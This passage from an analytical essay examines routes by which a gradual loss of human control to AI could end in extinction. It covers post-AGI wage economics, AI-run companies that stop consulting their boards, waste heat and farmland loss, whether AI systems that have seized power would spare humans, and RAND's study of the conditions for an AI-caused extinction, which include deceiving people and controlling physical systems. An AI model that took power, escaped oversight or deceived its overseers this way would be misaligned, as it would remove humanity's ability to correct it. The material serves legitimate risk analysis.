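where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land and A is the level of technology. AGI adds to L as if billions of workers had arrived. If labour and capital both grow 1,000-fold and land stays fixed, each worker has a thousandth as much land to work with. With c at 5%, pay falls by only 29% in terms of goods in general. But rents rise about 700-fold, so an hour's pay rents a thousandth as much land as before. Better technology raises pay and rents equally in this formula, so it cannot restore what workers have lost relative to landowners. It helps them to eat only if it reduces the land that food requires or raises pay faster than the price of food.

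In a purely human economy, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers starve, labour becomes scarce and pay recovers. This correction prevents extinction. With AGI it disappears, because machines replace the workers who die, and wages can settle at whatever it costs to run a machine. Epoch AI accepts that new technology could first raise pay faster than scarcity lowers it for many years. Barnett thinks this must end because growth of just 1% a year would multiply productivity by 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

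*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a more optimistic result. In this model, a worker earns at most the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. As computing power grows, labour's share of output falls towards zero, but total wages stay at least as high as they were before AGI. In the proof, workers could leave and recreate the old economy among themselves. They would then earn what they earned before, so an efficient market has to pay them at least that much to stay.

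The proof fails if land is scarce, as Restrepo acknowledges, because the breakaway workers would have to compete with the machines for it. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it did not, people own land as well as their labour, so their combined income would still rise. That is true of people as a whole, but those who rent could still lose income. Barnett and Restrepo therefore disagree more about how scarce land will be than about wages.

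Korinek expects automation to raise wages at first, because workers become more valuable in the tasks that machines cannot yet do. In one simulation, wages collapse after machines have taken over about 80% of tasks. If this is right, decades of rising pay would be weak evidence that people were safe. Korinek also expects wages to fall faster than the price of energy. Producing food takes a lot of energy, so food could become harder to afford.

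A common reply appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain by trading even if one is better at everything. The principle ensures that people can find work, but their wages may be too low to live on. Suppose a robot can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. The robot gives up ten reports for each meal it cooks and the person only one, so the person should do the cooking. But if a robot costs 10 cents an hour to hire, its meals cost one cent each in labor, and nobody will pay the person more than that.

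The economics writer Noah Smith makes a more careful version of the claim in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. People could keep well-paid jobs if something limited the amount of AI without limiting humans, such as a shortage of computing power or a legal cap on the land and energy that data centres may use. Robots would then be expensive to hire, so people's pay would rise. A legal cap would also leave land for farming, but only if the government could enforce it.

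People may also prefer some services from other humans. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* calls such goods "human-intrinsic" and gives the example of a concert, where the human performers are part of what the audience pays for. This preference could keep labour's share of the economy above zero. But Patel points out that only humans have it. Musicians and baristas can pay one another indefinitely, but when they buy machine-grown food, their money leaves the human economy and need not return. To keep buying food, they would still have to own something they could sell to the machine economy.

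For this reason the optimists' argument depends mostly on people owning capital. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect wages to collapse but most people to live much better anyway, because they also have income from investments and other sources. All three work at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, so they have a stake in automation. But investment income could become concentrated. Up to now, machines have needed workers, so adding machines has lowered the return on each one and raised wages. Trammell cites a review of 2,419 estimates that supports this for the United States. If robots can replace workers, the return no longer has to fall as machines are added, and whoever saves the largest share of their income eventually owns almost everything. Humans have to eat, so they can never save quite as large a share as a machine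 that reinvests all it earns.

In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), Kulveit objects that economists often change the numbers in their models while assuming that the structure of society stays the same. The objection applies to both sides. The models can show what happens to the price of land, but they assume that courts will keep recognising human owners.

### Whether firms would act against their shareholders

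In a comment on Critch's post about the Production Web, Paul Christiano asked how companies could end up killing their own shareholders. He argued that a company run by AI that really served its owners would automate, trade and grow like all the others, but the owners could still decide what to do with the proceeds and would presumably spend some on food. If food or oxygen ran short, their AI systems would work as hard to secure more as to build factories. He asked which decision by such a company would harm its owners.

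Critch answered that the change would come in small steps. At first, the AI chief executive checks its plans with the board. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to go ahead without them, even after it warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch also objected to treating a system as simply aligned or not, because tiny faults compound. A system that keeps 99.99% of its owners' intentions at each of a million steps ends up with practically none of them.

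Christiano considered this an ordinary case of misalignment. Alignment research is meant to prevent a system from moving further and further from what its owners want while keeping them satisfied from day to day. He also thought that caring for people would cost too little to decide the competition. If most investors saved 99% of their income and one saved 95%, that investor's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. Even this may be too pessimistic, since the loss is only about 31% if wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate. In the example with land rents up 1,000-fold, feeding everyone would take about 0.25% of world output.

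Critch agreed that the long-run cost is tiny but expected the damage to happen early, when companies that ignore human needs could quickly overtake the others. Carl Shulman found it hard to believe that governments would allow this. He argued that a few great powers control most of the world's economy and have regulated companies for much weaker reasons than preventing their own extinction. Their AI advisers, if they were honest, would also warn them in time.

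Christiano's challenge succeeds against the original story. The shareholders would die only if their companies stopped serving them, in which case misaligned systems would cause most of the harm, or if they lost their property in some other way. But the challenge applies only to shareholders. A company could serve its owners perfectly and still put a data centre on a field that used to feed a thousand tenants. Many people could therefore starve in an economy run by obedient machines, but humans would go extinct only if the owners died too, whether or not they objected.

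### Industrial dehumanization and the acceptance of successors

In 2024 Critch used the term "industrial dehumanization" for a process in which companies automate one industry after another until the automated industries can sustain themselves without people. In this scenario, industries that serve only humans, such as farming and healthcare, decline, and people then die from pollution, exhausted resources, war or a combination of these. Critch considers this more likely to cause extinction than an early loss of control over AI.

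Unlike in the Production Web, the machines in this process may do exactly as they are told. Critch expects between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate the process willingly, and calls their attitude "successionism". Successionists expect machines to replace humanity within a lifetime and accept this. Some believe that humanity doesn't deserve to survive, while others think a future of enhanced or artificial minds is worth the sacrifice. More obedient AI would not help, because it would be obeying people who did not care whether humans survived.

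The evidence that AI developers hold successionist views is thin. Critch estimates from conversations with hundreds of colleagues that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, hold them, but what people say in conversation may not predict what they would do with their own families' lives at stake. Milder views are also easy to mistake for successionism. One reader, commenting on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, defended a peaceful handover of power to AI systems because they might deserve the future as much as human children do. Parents usually hope to live on after their children take over, so this argument supports accepting disempowerment but not death.

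A small minority could still matter if its wealth grew faster than everyone else's. Successionists have no reason to spend money on farms or hospitals for others, and they can hand any decision to a machine. If they began with 1% of the world's resources and grew 5% a year faster than other people, they would hold half after about 94 years. With a 20% advantage, it would take about 25 years. But judging by Christiano's figures, avoiding the cost of caring for humans would probably save too little to create such an advantage. Most of the advantage would have to come from delegating decisions faster, and people who wanted to live could copy at least some of that.

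One reader replied to Critch that people strongly opposed to extinction hold most of the world's wealth and political power, so the hard part would be agreeing that extinction was coming. Critch proposes that humans act as a special interest group and permanently protect the industries that keep them alive. Businesses in those industries also have a motive to lobby for keeping their customers alive. Another reader asked how humans could keep this up with no economic, political or military power. Critch answered that they couldn't, and would have to keep some power to avoid extinction. Any such protection therefore has to be in place before people lose control.

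### What machines need before they can do without people

The machine economy has to be able to run without people before it can safely let them all die. Robots would have to mine and refine metals, generate power, make chips, build more robots, and transport and repair all of it. The economy would not need human customers, because a steelworks could sell to a company that builds power stations, which could sell electricity to the steelworks. Korinek says such an economy could run "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines".

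The last few tasks to be automated matter most. Korinek gives the example of a product that takes 100 steps, of which machines can do 99. The remaining step limits how much anyone can make. In the strictest version, if people have to do 1% of all work and cannot do it faster, output can grow at most 100-fold before every worker is busy with that 1%. Growing 1,000-fold would require their share to fall to 0.1%. Until machines can do everything, whoever runs the economy has a strong reason to keep the necessary workers alive, and those workers can threaten to stop working. This protects people with the right skills more than others, and the protection weakens as engineers find ways around the remaining steps.

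By late 2026 robots could do many single stages of production, such as welding, sorting and packing, but no machine economy was close to running by itself. Trammell told Patel in June that, in a sense, nothing had yet been completely automated. A factory might have hardly any workers, but people still helped make its machines and the materials in them. Across the whole supply chain, capital earns only about half of the value of American computers and electronics, and this share has been very stable. Korinek estimates that purely mental work makes up only 10% to 20% of the economy, so even superhuman software could not automate most of it without robots. But if mental work became very cheap, automating physical work would be far more profitable and would probably attract heavy investment.

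## Industrial growth that makes the Earth unliveable, and whether humans would be spared

An economy that no longer needs human labour can grow much faster than today's, because it can manufacture its own workers. If that growth stayed on Earth, it would eventually overheat the planet and cover the farmland, and it might threaten the oxygen supply. Human survival would then depend on whether AI systems judged people to be worth the effort of saving.

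### How fast machines could multiply

New factories achieve little today without people to staff them. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, asks what would happen if robots removed this limit. Binder used US government data to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. The data record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the aluminium that aircraft makers buy. With the production methods of 2017, output would double about once a year.

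The first doublings would take longer because today's economy makes few robots and lacks the machine tools to make many more. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years, and again in another two. Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, estimates that doing without fossil fuels would also lengthen the doubling time, from about 11 months to about a year and a half.

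Better technology could make growth much faster. *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a solar panel like the plastic sheeting farmers spread over soil. Robots would roll it out on the ground, and it would last a year. A power system built from these panels, including batteries and long transmission lines, would produce the energy used to make it in about ten days. Even counting the factories, solar power could double every ten days to a month. But robots and computer chips have longer supply chains, so the economy as a whole might not grow as fast.

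These calculations concern what is physically possible. Vasco Grilo, introducing a repost of Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that they provide very little evidence of how likely such growth is. Binder does give one reason to expect it: any state or country that banned the robots would fall behind those that did not, as in Critch's Production Web.

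### Waste heat

Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, even if it does useful work first. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) calculates how much this extra heat would warm the Earth.

Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at 1,360 watts per square metre, which averages 340 over the whole globe, day and night. The planet reflects about 30% of this and absorbs the remaining 238 watts per square metre, or roughly 121,000 terawatts in total. People used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of 20.5 terawatts, or 0.04 watts per square metre. Greenhouse gases from human activity currently add 2.7 watts per square metre, almost 70 times as much.

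If machines release an amount of heat Q and the planet absorbs an amount of sunlight F, the warming is

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/F)^¼ − 1],

where T₀ is the present average temperature, 288 kelvins or about 15 °C. The fourth root appears because the heat that a warm body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Applied to the figures above, the formula gives these results:

| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | World energy use, in terawatts | Doublings from today | Warming | Likely effect |
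|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,200 | 6 | 0.7 °C | Comparable to climate change so far |
| 9% | 10,400 | 9 | 6 °C | Possible worldwide collapse of biodiversity |
| 18% | 21,500 | 10 | 12 °C | Large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals |
| 72% | 88,000 | 12 | 42 °C | The planet begins to lose its water |
| 100% | 121,000 | 12.5 | 54 °C | Average temperature near 70 °C |

The 0.7 °C in the first row is probably too low, because the formula leaves out changes in clouds, ice and water vapour. When Balbi and Lingam checked it against climate simulations for heavily industrial regions, it gave 0.36 °C where the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54. One per cent of absorbed sunlight is 2.4 watts per square metre, nearly as much as greenhouse gases add now, and those have already warmed the world by more than 1 °C. Warming of one or two degrees is therefore a better guess. It would do a lot of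 damage on top of that from greenhouse gases, but it would not kill everyone.

If energy use doubled every year, waste heat would still look like a modest problem after six years, but much of the world would be too hot to live in after ten. Those ten doublings would take about 700 years if energy use grew 1% a year, or 14 to 22 years if it followed Binder's path for electricity and later doublings took one to two years each. The economist Wim Naudé similarly estimates that growth would reach its thermodynamic limit about 26 years after the invention of artificial superintelligence.

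The table shows the temperatures at which the planet would eventually settle. The oceans would delay the warming, probably by some years, so machines could pass a deadly level of energy use before people felt its full effect. The notes from Redwood Research mention boiling the oceans as one way industrial expansion might kill people, but people would die of heat long before the oceans boiled away. Even if machines released as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the sun, and none of it escaped, boiling away all the water would take about 900 years.

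Solar power would add less heat than nuclear power, because the sunlight arrives anyway. Panels warm the planet mainly by absorbing light it would otherwise have reflected. In Balbi and Lingam's model, perfectly black and perfectly efficient panels add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt they supply. By the same arithmetic, panels that turned a quarter of the light into electricity would add 1.2 watts, compared with about 3 for a typical nuclear power station. With solar power, energy use could therefore double once or twice more before the planet became equally hot.

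Machines could also put sunshades in space, spread reflective particles in the air, or move industry off the planet. According to 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, waste heat is the hardest of the Earth's limits to engineer around, and it would eventually push industry into space. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that collectors there could capture a billion times as much solar energy as collectors on Earth.

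But machines would have no reason of their own to leave before the Earth became too hot for people. Balbi and Lingam point out that growth might cause a collapse that slows it and so saves the species responsible. Such a collapse would protect people only if those who suffer from the heat also run the factories. In a human economy, workers would fall ill and production would stop, but a robot steelworks could keep running at temperatures that would kill people, provided its electronics stayed cool.

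### Farmland and oxygen

Solar-powered machines would probably cover the farmland before the heat became deadly. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that panels on all the world's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts, roughly eight doublings from today. Material shortages would probably not prevent this. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out at around 100 terawatts, but seawater contains iodine, and other panel designs should work without caesium. Copper would run short only when panels covered most of the land.

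Crops occupy about 12% of the world's land, so machines that spared all of it would still have 88% of the power. They would lose less than a fifth of a doubling, or about ten weeks of growth in an economy that doubles every year. A single authority could easily accept that delay, but competing firms would find it harder to spare the land, because a firm bidding for one field doesn't have to consider what happens once all the fields are gone.

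Oxygen is much less of a worry. The air contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of it, and burning fossil fuels uses nearly 40 billion tonnes a year. At that rate it would last about 30,000 years. If that rate doubled 15 times, a single year's burning would use it all. People would be in trouble slightly sooner, since even the highest permanent towns have about half the oxygen available at sea level.

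However, the fuel would run out long before the oxygen. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, fossil fuel resources contain at least 7.5 trillion tonnes of carbon. Burning it all would use only about 2% of the oxygen in the air. The carbon dioxide would do far more harm. If none of it dissolved in the sea, the air would hold about nine times as much carbon dioxide as it does now, enough to warm the planet by 9 or 10 °C on the usual estimate of 3 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide. Machines might still remove oxygen on purpose, because it corrodes metal, but they would have to find an enormous quantity of something else to combine it with. Heat and the loss of farmland are the by-products that could realistically kill people.

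### What it would cost to spare people

In notes published by Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt supposes that AI systems have seized effectively all power and estimates what they would give up by keeping people alive. They would lose resources mainly through delay. Distant galaxies keep moving permanently out of reach as the universe expands, so a civilization that sets out later can reach slightly fewer of them. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would delay the AI systems' spread into space by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. They would lose probably well under a billionth of the resources they could ever obtain.

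The cost depends on what they save:

- To save the biosphere, machines would have to do more of their growing away from the Earth. Greenblatt expects this to take less than three extra years and probably less than one, at a cost of around a billionth of long-run resources.
- To save people without the biosphere, they could expand at full speed until they were able to build shelters, pause while they moved everyone inside, and then carry on. People would survive on a planet where nothing else did.
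- To save only minds, they could scan people's brains and run the copies, known as uploads, on computers. The notes put the cost at perhaps a trillionth. Greenblatt later wrote in the comments that finding and scanning everyone would cause about as much delay as sheltering them, so the saving may be smaller than this suggests.

As industry grew, sheltering humans would take a smaller share of its energy. Suppose that keeping one person alive in a shelter takes 10 kilowatts, mostly to grow food under lamps. Sheltering everyone alive today would then take 82 terawatts, four times what the world uses now. Once energy use had doubled nine times, waste heat alone would be warming the planet by 6 °C, but the shelters would need less than 1% of the machines' energy. A refuge for 10,000 people would need only 100 megawatts, the output of a small power station. Preventing extinction would therefore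 take far less energy than keeping most people alive.

Uploads are a doubtful form of survival. Greenblatt does not count an upload as a death if the person agreed to it or would accept it on reflection, but does if AI systems store the copy and never run it. One reader of the Redwood Research notes argued that storage might be the more attractive choice, because the AI could later trade the copies with a wider range of partners and could still rebuild the solar system for any partner who wanted living humans. Another reader suspected that many people, especially religious people who hope their souls will live on, would find this more frightening than death.

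### Why AI systems might bother

AI systems might spare humans because they care about them slightly. They learn from a great deal of material by and about humans, and some concern for humans might survive even if their main goals are quite different. Greenblatt argues that humans give some weight to what other intelligent beings want, although this is a very specific thing to care about. A sceptical reader of the Redwood Research notes replied that this argument generalises from a single example. Humans, unlike AI systems, evolved in small groups whose members had to deal with one another repeatedly.

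A commenter on Redwood Research's blog raises a different objection. If developers had given an AI real concern for people, it probably would not have taken over. If they had only half succeeded, the AI might have a distorted kind of concern that it could satisfy by simulating crude humans who praise its work all day. Greenblatt expects a small amount of genuine concern to appear without serious effort beyond what companies do for commercial reasons.

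The other main motive is trade. An AI that expands into space might meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humans alive. Some philosophers also take seriously acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each predict what the other would do and act as if they had made a deal. For example, if quantum physics implies that the universe has other branches, humans in one of them might have solved alignment. They could then use part of their resources for something this AI wants, provided that it spares the humans here. An AI might also suspect that it is in a simulation, and that whoever runs it will reward the AI for treating people well.

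Critics object that humans in other branches may be too few to offer much, and that aliens would have to care about humans in particular, so much that a trillion other happy beings could not make up for losing them. They also say the highest bidder might want people in a zoo, frozen, or preserved as a curiosity. Greenblatt replied that it would be rather surprising if the highest bidder wanted something about as bad for people as death. That seems right, but the argument still relies on buyers whom nobody has observed, while an AI's slight care for humans at least has a known source in its training data.

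### Whether a slight preference is enough

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are the best-known opponents of the view that AI would spare people. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argued that an AI would have uses for the matter and energy people depend on, and would need a positive reason to leave people alone. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he added that wanting unfamiliar beings to flourish in their own way is itself a human value, which other minds would not automatically share.

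The Earth receives less than half a billionth of the sun's output, so machines that surrounded the sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose almost no energy. Yudkowsky argued that they would still need a reason to leave it. He compared asking for the gap to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman then worth about 170 billion dollars, for 77 dollars, which is the same fraction of his wealth. Arnault would hardly notice the loss, but he doesn't give 77 dollars to everyone who asks.

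Greenblatt accepts this but disagrees about what happens if AI systems have a very weak motive to spare people. The disagreement depends on whether the systems measure the resources needed to spare people as a fraction of what they own or as an absolute amount.

In an example from the comments on the blog, an AI loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use. Killing eight billion people would lose it eight billion points, so it would give up the solar system to save them. But if waiting a year meant losing a billionth of the reachable universe, which is about one galaxy, it would lose a hundred billion stars, worth 100 trillion points. It would therefore wait only about 42 minutes to save them. An AI willing to use a billionth of whatever it had for human survival would instead wait the full year.

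One critic of the Redwood Research notes considered the first kind of AI more natural. The critic argued that someone who values a peach at five dollars and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that this describes a slight preference, whereas caring slightly means being willing to give up a tiny share of one's resources even after discovering how large they are. People often behave this way, and Greenblatt suggested that even fairly committed utilitarians would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The critic answered that insensitivity to scale is a human peculiarity, and that a superintelligent system with the same habit would be bad at many other things.

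Greenblatt did not think it obvious that advanced minds would care only about how matter ends up arranged across the universe, and nobody has evidence about how an AI would weigh people against galaxies. A system trained to do jobs for people might well learn rules against killing that don't depend on any such comparison, which somewhat favours Greenblatt's side. But those rules would have to persist after the machines had redesigned themselves many times.

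Other objections in the comments are about how an AI would act on weak motives. It might have many weak preferences about the Earth, and some, like the goal of ending cancer in Hobson's example, would be easiest to satisfy with no people left. Greenblatt answered that people could live in shelters while the AI did something else with the planet. Another reader suggested that an AI might satisfy a preference for humans with an imitation that needs fewer resources, as a child who wants a pet may accept a soft toy.

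### Which motives would survive competition

The estimate of a billionth applies to a patient AI with no rivals to fear. The Redwood Research notes list several conditions under which an AI's slight care for humans would not be enough to save most people, and a gradual loss of control makes all of them more likely.

Greenblatt's arithmetic fails if an AI is so impatient that it loses much more than a millionth of what it values when it waits a month. Very few investors are patient enough to stay under that limit. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a month's delay reduces the value of a return by about 0.4%, roughly 4,000 times the limit. Greenblatt notes that impatient AI systems would also have less reason to seize power and would be more willing to make deals with people. But in a gradual failure, AI systems can gain power without planning a takeover for the sake of the distant future, because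 companies hand it to them. Companies train these systems to earn good returns within a few years, and the systems might keep that short horizon.

AI systems would also lose more by pausing if they were in a race and could not coordinate. If two machine economies are equal in size and double every year, one that stops for a month ends up about 6% smaller than its rival. If they double every 16 days, it ends up about a quarter of its rival's size. A pause that otherwise forfeits only a billionth of the reachable universe in the long run could therefore mean losing everything to a competitor. Selection for fast expansion would add to the pressure by favouring systems that never paused.

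The remaining condition is neglect, in which an AI might sincerely prefer people to live but never arrange it. Human organisations are bad at pursuing extremely small aims unrelated to their main work, even aims that need few resources, because every aim takes some attention and organisation. Greenblatt considers such neglect plausible but unlikely for an AI in charge of a huge industrial expansion. It seems more likely when thousands of AI systems each run one company or department and none is responsible for keeping humanity alive.

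Competition between AIs has one advantage, though, because only one of them needs to build a refuge. Suppose there are ten powerful systems, and each has an independent 30% chance of caring enough to shelter some people. There is a 97% chance that at least one of them does, but only about a one in 170,000 chance that all ten do. Saving the biosphere would require nearly all of them to care, because a single system that kept expanding on Earth could overheat it for everyone. Greenblatt similarly argues that growth would continue if even some of the systems wanted it and the others neither reached an agreement with them nor fought them. People are therefore much more likely to survive in shelters than on an Earth with an intact biosphere.

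The 97% is optimistic in two ways. Developers train their systems on similar data with similar methods, so if one system does not care about people, the others probably don't either. A system that cares must also be able to defend its refuge and keep maintaining it, while rivals that have no refuge to maintain grow faster. A refuge for 10,000 people would hardly slow the system's growth, but a refuge for everyone might, especially in the early years.

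Competition between AI systems would probably weaken their interest in trade with aliens or distant humans more than it would weaken any slight care for people. The benefits of trade would come long after the race was over, so only a patient system that expected to win would have much reason to wait for them. The prospect of trade would matter more as a reason to spare people if the systems first agreed to stop racing. If they all paused for the same month, none would fall behind, and saving everyone would again require only a tiny sacrifice. They would also have their own reason to limit heat, since computers need cooling, but the limit that suited them might be far too high for people.

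People could try to set a limit while they still had the power to. A rule that kept waste heat below 1% of absorbed sunlight would let the world's energy use grow almost 60-fold, and machine industry could keep growing in space. But every country would have to obey the rule, and it would not restrain anyone until energy use had doubled nearly six times. By then, people might no longer be able to enforce it.

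## What separates extinction from collapse, captivity and lasting loss of control

Each of the four routes could kill billions of people without ending the species, and people who write about AI often blur the difference. Axios notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that some people who estimate the chance of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilization. In their taxonomy, Critch and Tsimerman call an event "omnicidal" if it kills all or almost all humans. If "almost all" meant 99.99%, about 800,000 people would be left, and they might recover if conditions allowed.

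### What would have to happen for everyone to die

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg describe three layers of defence. People can prevent a disaster, respond to it before it spreads across the world, or survive it in enough places to rebuild. The chance of extinction is then

p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that prevention fails, g is the chance that the response then fails too, and e is the chance that the resulting global catastrophe eventually finishes off the survivors. If each is 10%, an invented figure, the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000. Prevention and response both need people who can change what is happening, and disempowered people can't. If c and g therefore rise to 100%, the chance of extinction rises to 1 in 10, and everything depends on whether some people can live through the catastrophe.

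Something can kill all humans directly only if it reaches all of them, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think this would hardly ever happen by chance. It would have to be present everywhere, like a poison throughout the atmosphere; travel with people, like a disease; or be an intelligent agent that searches for survivors. A disease would have to reach even submarine crews, people in shelters and peoples who avoid outsiders.

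Humanity could also die out more slowly if the catastrophe ruins people's surroundings or if their society loses an ability it needs, such as adapting to new conditions. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think the loss of such an ability might take hundreds or thousands of years to cause extinction.

A ruined environment is fatal only if it outlasts people's supplies. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied the aftermath of civilizational collapse for the Forethought Foundation, estimates that leftover food and other goods would keep survivors alive for one to ten years. Many of them could learn to farm or fish in that time. The cold after a nuclear war or an asteroid impact would last a decade at most, so anyone who survived it could return to ordinary farming. Waste heat from industry, however, continues for as long as the machines keep running.

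### How few people could recover

The minimum viable population is the smallest group with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. Rodriguez estimates it at 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. Falling below it would not make extinction certain. The 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, although they have higher rates of several inherited diseases.

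*Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of otters in Wales and England, sets out a similar rule of thumb from conservation biology. A population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid harmful inbreeding in the short term, and at least 500 to stay able to adapt in the long term. Some biologists want to double both numbers. Effective size measures how fast a population loses genetic diversity and is usually much smaller than the head count, so an effective size of 500 could mean a few thousand people.

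Researchers who design hypothetical starships have studied the question in more detail, because their passengers would be isolated for centuries. *World ships* (2020) reviews their estimates. The anthropologist John Moore suggested a crew of 80 to 150, but when other researchers simulated 150 people over 200 years, inbreeding became a problem and only about 50 remained. Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, found that a crew of 98 could last for 6,300 years. Cameron Smith recommended 14,000 to 44,000 people, with a minimum of 10,000, so that a healthy breeding population would arrive even if there were a catastrophe on the way.

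The estimates differ so much partly because they assume different amounts of management. In Marin and Beluffi's model, the crew reviews its numbers every year and restricts who may have children, with whom and how many. The model leaves out mutation and the random loss of genes, so they call 98 a lower limit. Such a crew lives more like animals in a well-run zoo than like survivors of a disaster. Captive humans could therefore survive in smaller numbers than free humans could, as long as their keepers stayed interested in them.

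*Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* objects that the genetic estimates ignore how much labour and engineering a small group needs. Survivors on Earth would have breathable air and probably wild food, but they would still face droughts, storms and epidemics. Rodriguez therefore thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls below a threshold somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000, far above the genetic minimum.

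Above that range, people's best protection is living in many separate places. If n groups each have an independent chance q of dying out, the chance that all of them do is qⁿ. The table applies this to Rodriguez's examples with 800,000 survivors. The last column adds an invented 10% chance that a single cause kills every group.

| Groups of survivors | Chance that each dies out | Chance that all die out | With a 10% chance of a shared cause |
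|---|---|---|---|
| 800 groups of 1,000 | 99% | 1 in 3,000 | 10% |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 5,000 | 10% |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 99% | 45% | 50% |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 80% | 17% | 25% |

Rodriguez considers 99% too pessimistic for groups of 10,000, and gives upper limits of 90% for groups of that size and 80% for groups of 100,000. In the first two rows, nearly all the danger in the last column comes from the shared cause, because being scattered protects people very well against many separate misfortunes but hardly at all against one that happens everywhere.

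### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse as success.

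The team examined three means:

- Nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched every warhead in the world. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction like this.
- Engineered diseases might cause extinction, and the team could not rule it out. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves, because the AI would have to reach them by some further effort.
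- Deliberate heating of the planet could leave humans nowhere to live. The report called this a true extinction threat, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), but it was unclear what AI would contribute.

The team also concluded that an AI would fail to cause human extinction unless it aimed to do so, controlled the physical systems involved, could persuade or deceive people until it was too late, and could keep running without human maintainers. In all three scenarios, RAND considered extinction implausible unless someone was deliberately trying to cause it.

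Today's data centres would soon stop working without people, which is reassuring about AI in the near future. It is much less reassuring about a gradual loss of control, in which people hand over the physical systems themselves and the machine economy can eventually maintain itself. Deception then matters less and less, because people who discover a danger can no longer stop it.

The remaining condition is an objective to cause extinction. RAND argued that nobody could overheat the planet by accident, because the work would have to stay hidden from human observers. Machines that held all the power would not need to hide it, and their waste heat could make the planet unliveable even if no system aimed to kill people.

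### Whether isolated peoples would survive

Otto Barten argues that people in the Amazon and on remote islands would outlive a failure of technology, which is convincing if the technology simply breaks down. Many other people can also feed themselves, and Rodriguez estimates that there are one to two billion subsistence farmers. If a disaster killed half of humanity but left the climate unchanged, more than 50 million people would very likely have the skills and resources to live without modern food and water systems.

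City dwellers would do worse. Rodriguez cites the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 trained and well-supplied explorers died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. The people who depend least on technology would therefore have the best chance of surviving a breakdown.

Isolated forest tribes may have the worst chance of survival if machine industry keeps expanding. A breakdown would stop the factories and leave the forest standing, but an expanding industry would keep moving into new places for land, minerals or sunlight, whether or not it had detected a tribe there. Its heat would also spread around the whole planet, and people without machines would have no cooled shelter when the forest became too hot. The people most likely to survive the heat would be those in sealed shelters with their own power supply, who would be nearly helpless in a breakdown.

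The two dangers could also come one after the other. In Christiano's cascade of failures, powerful AI systems remain after much of the automation has stopped working. If those systems can still build robots and chips, they can start expanding again, and the people who survived the breakdown will be in their way. If the chip factories have failed too, the machines will wear out and the subsistence farmers will outlast them. The refuge argument therefore depends on showing that machine industry would stop.

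### Species that people have wiped out

People have rarely destroyed a species on purpose. The best-known case is the smallpox virus, which caused its last natural infection in 1977. Health workers had spent years finding outbreaks and vaccinating the people around each patient. They succeeded because the virus infects only humans and because its rash made cases easy to find. Rats and malaria mosquitoes have outlasted much longer campaigns because they breed quickly and live in many places. Even the smallpox virus is not quite gone, because two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, keep samples for research.

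Species die out far more often as a side effect of something else than through deliberate extermination. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025) lists the destruction and fragmentation of habitats, pollution and overuse among the causes of biodiversity loss. Infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of the known extinctions between 1500 and 2008. Large numbers don't guarantee survival. North America had billions of passenger pigeons in the 19th century, but people hunted them commercially and cut down their forests, and the last one died in a zoo in 1914.

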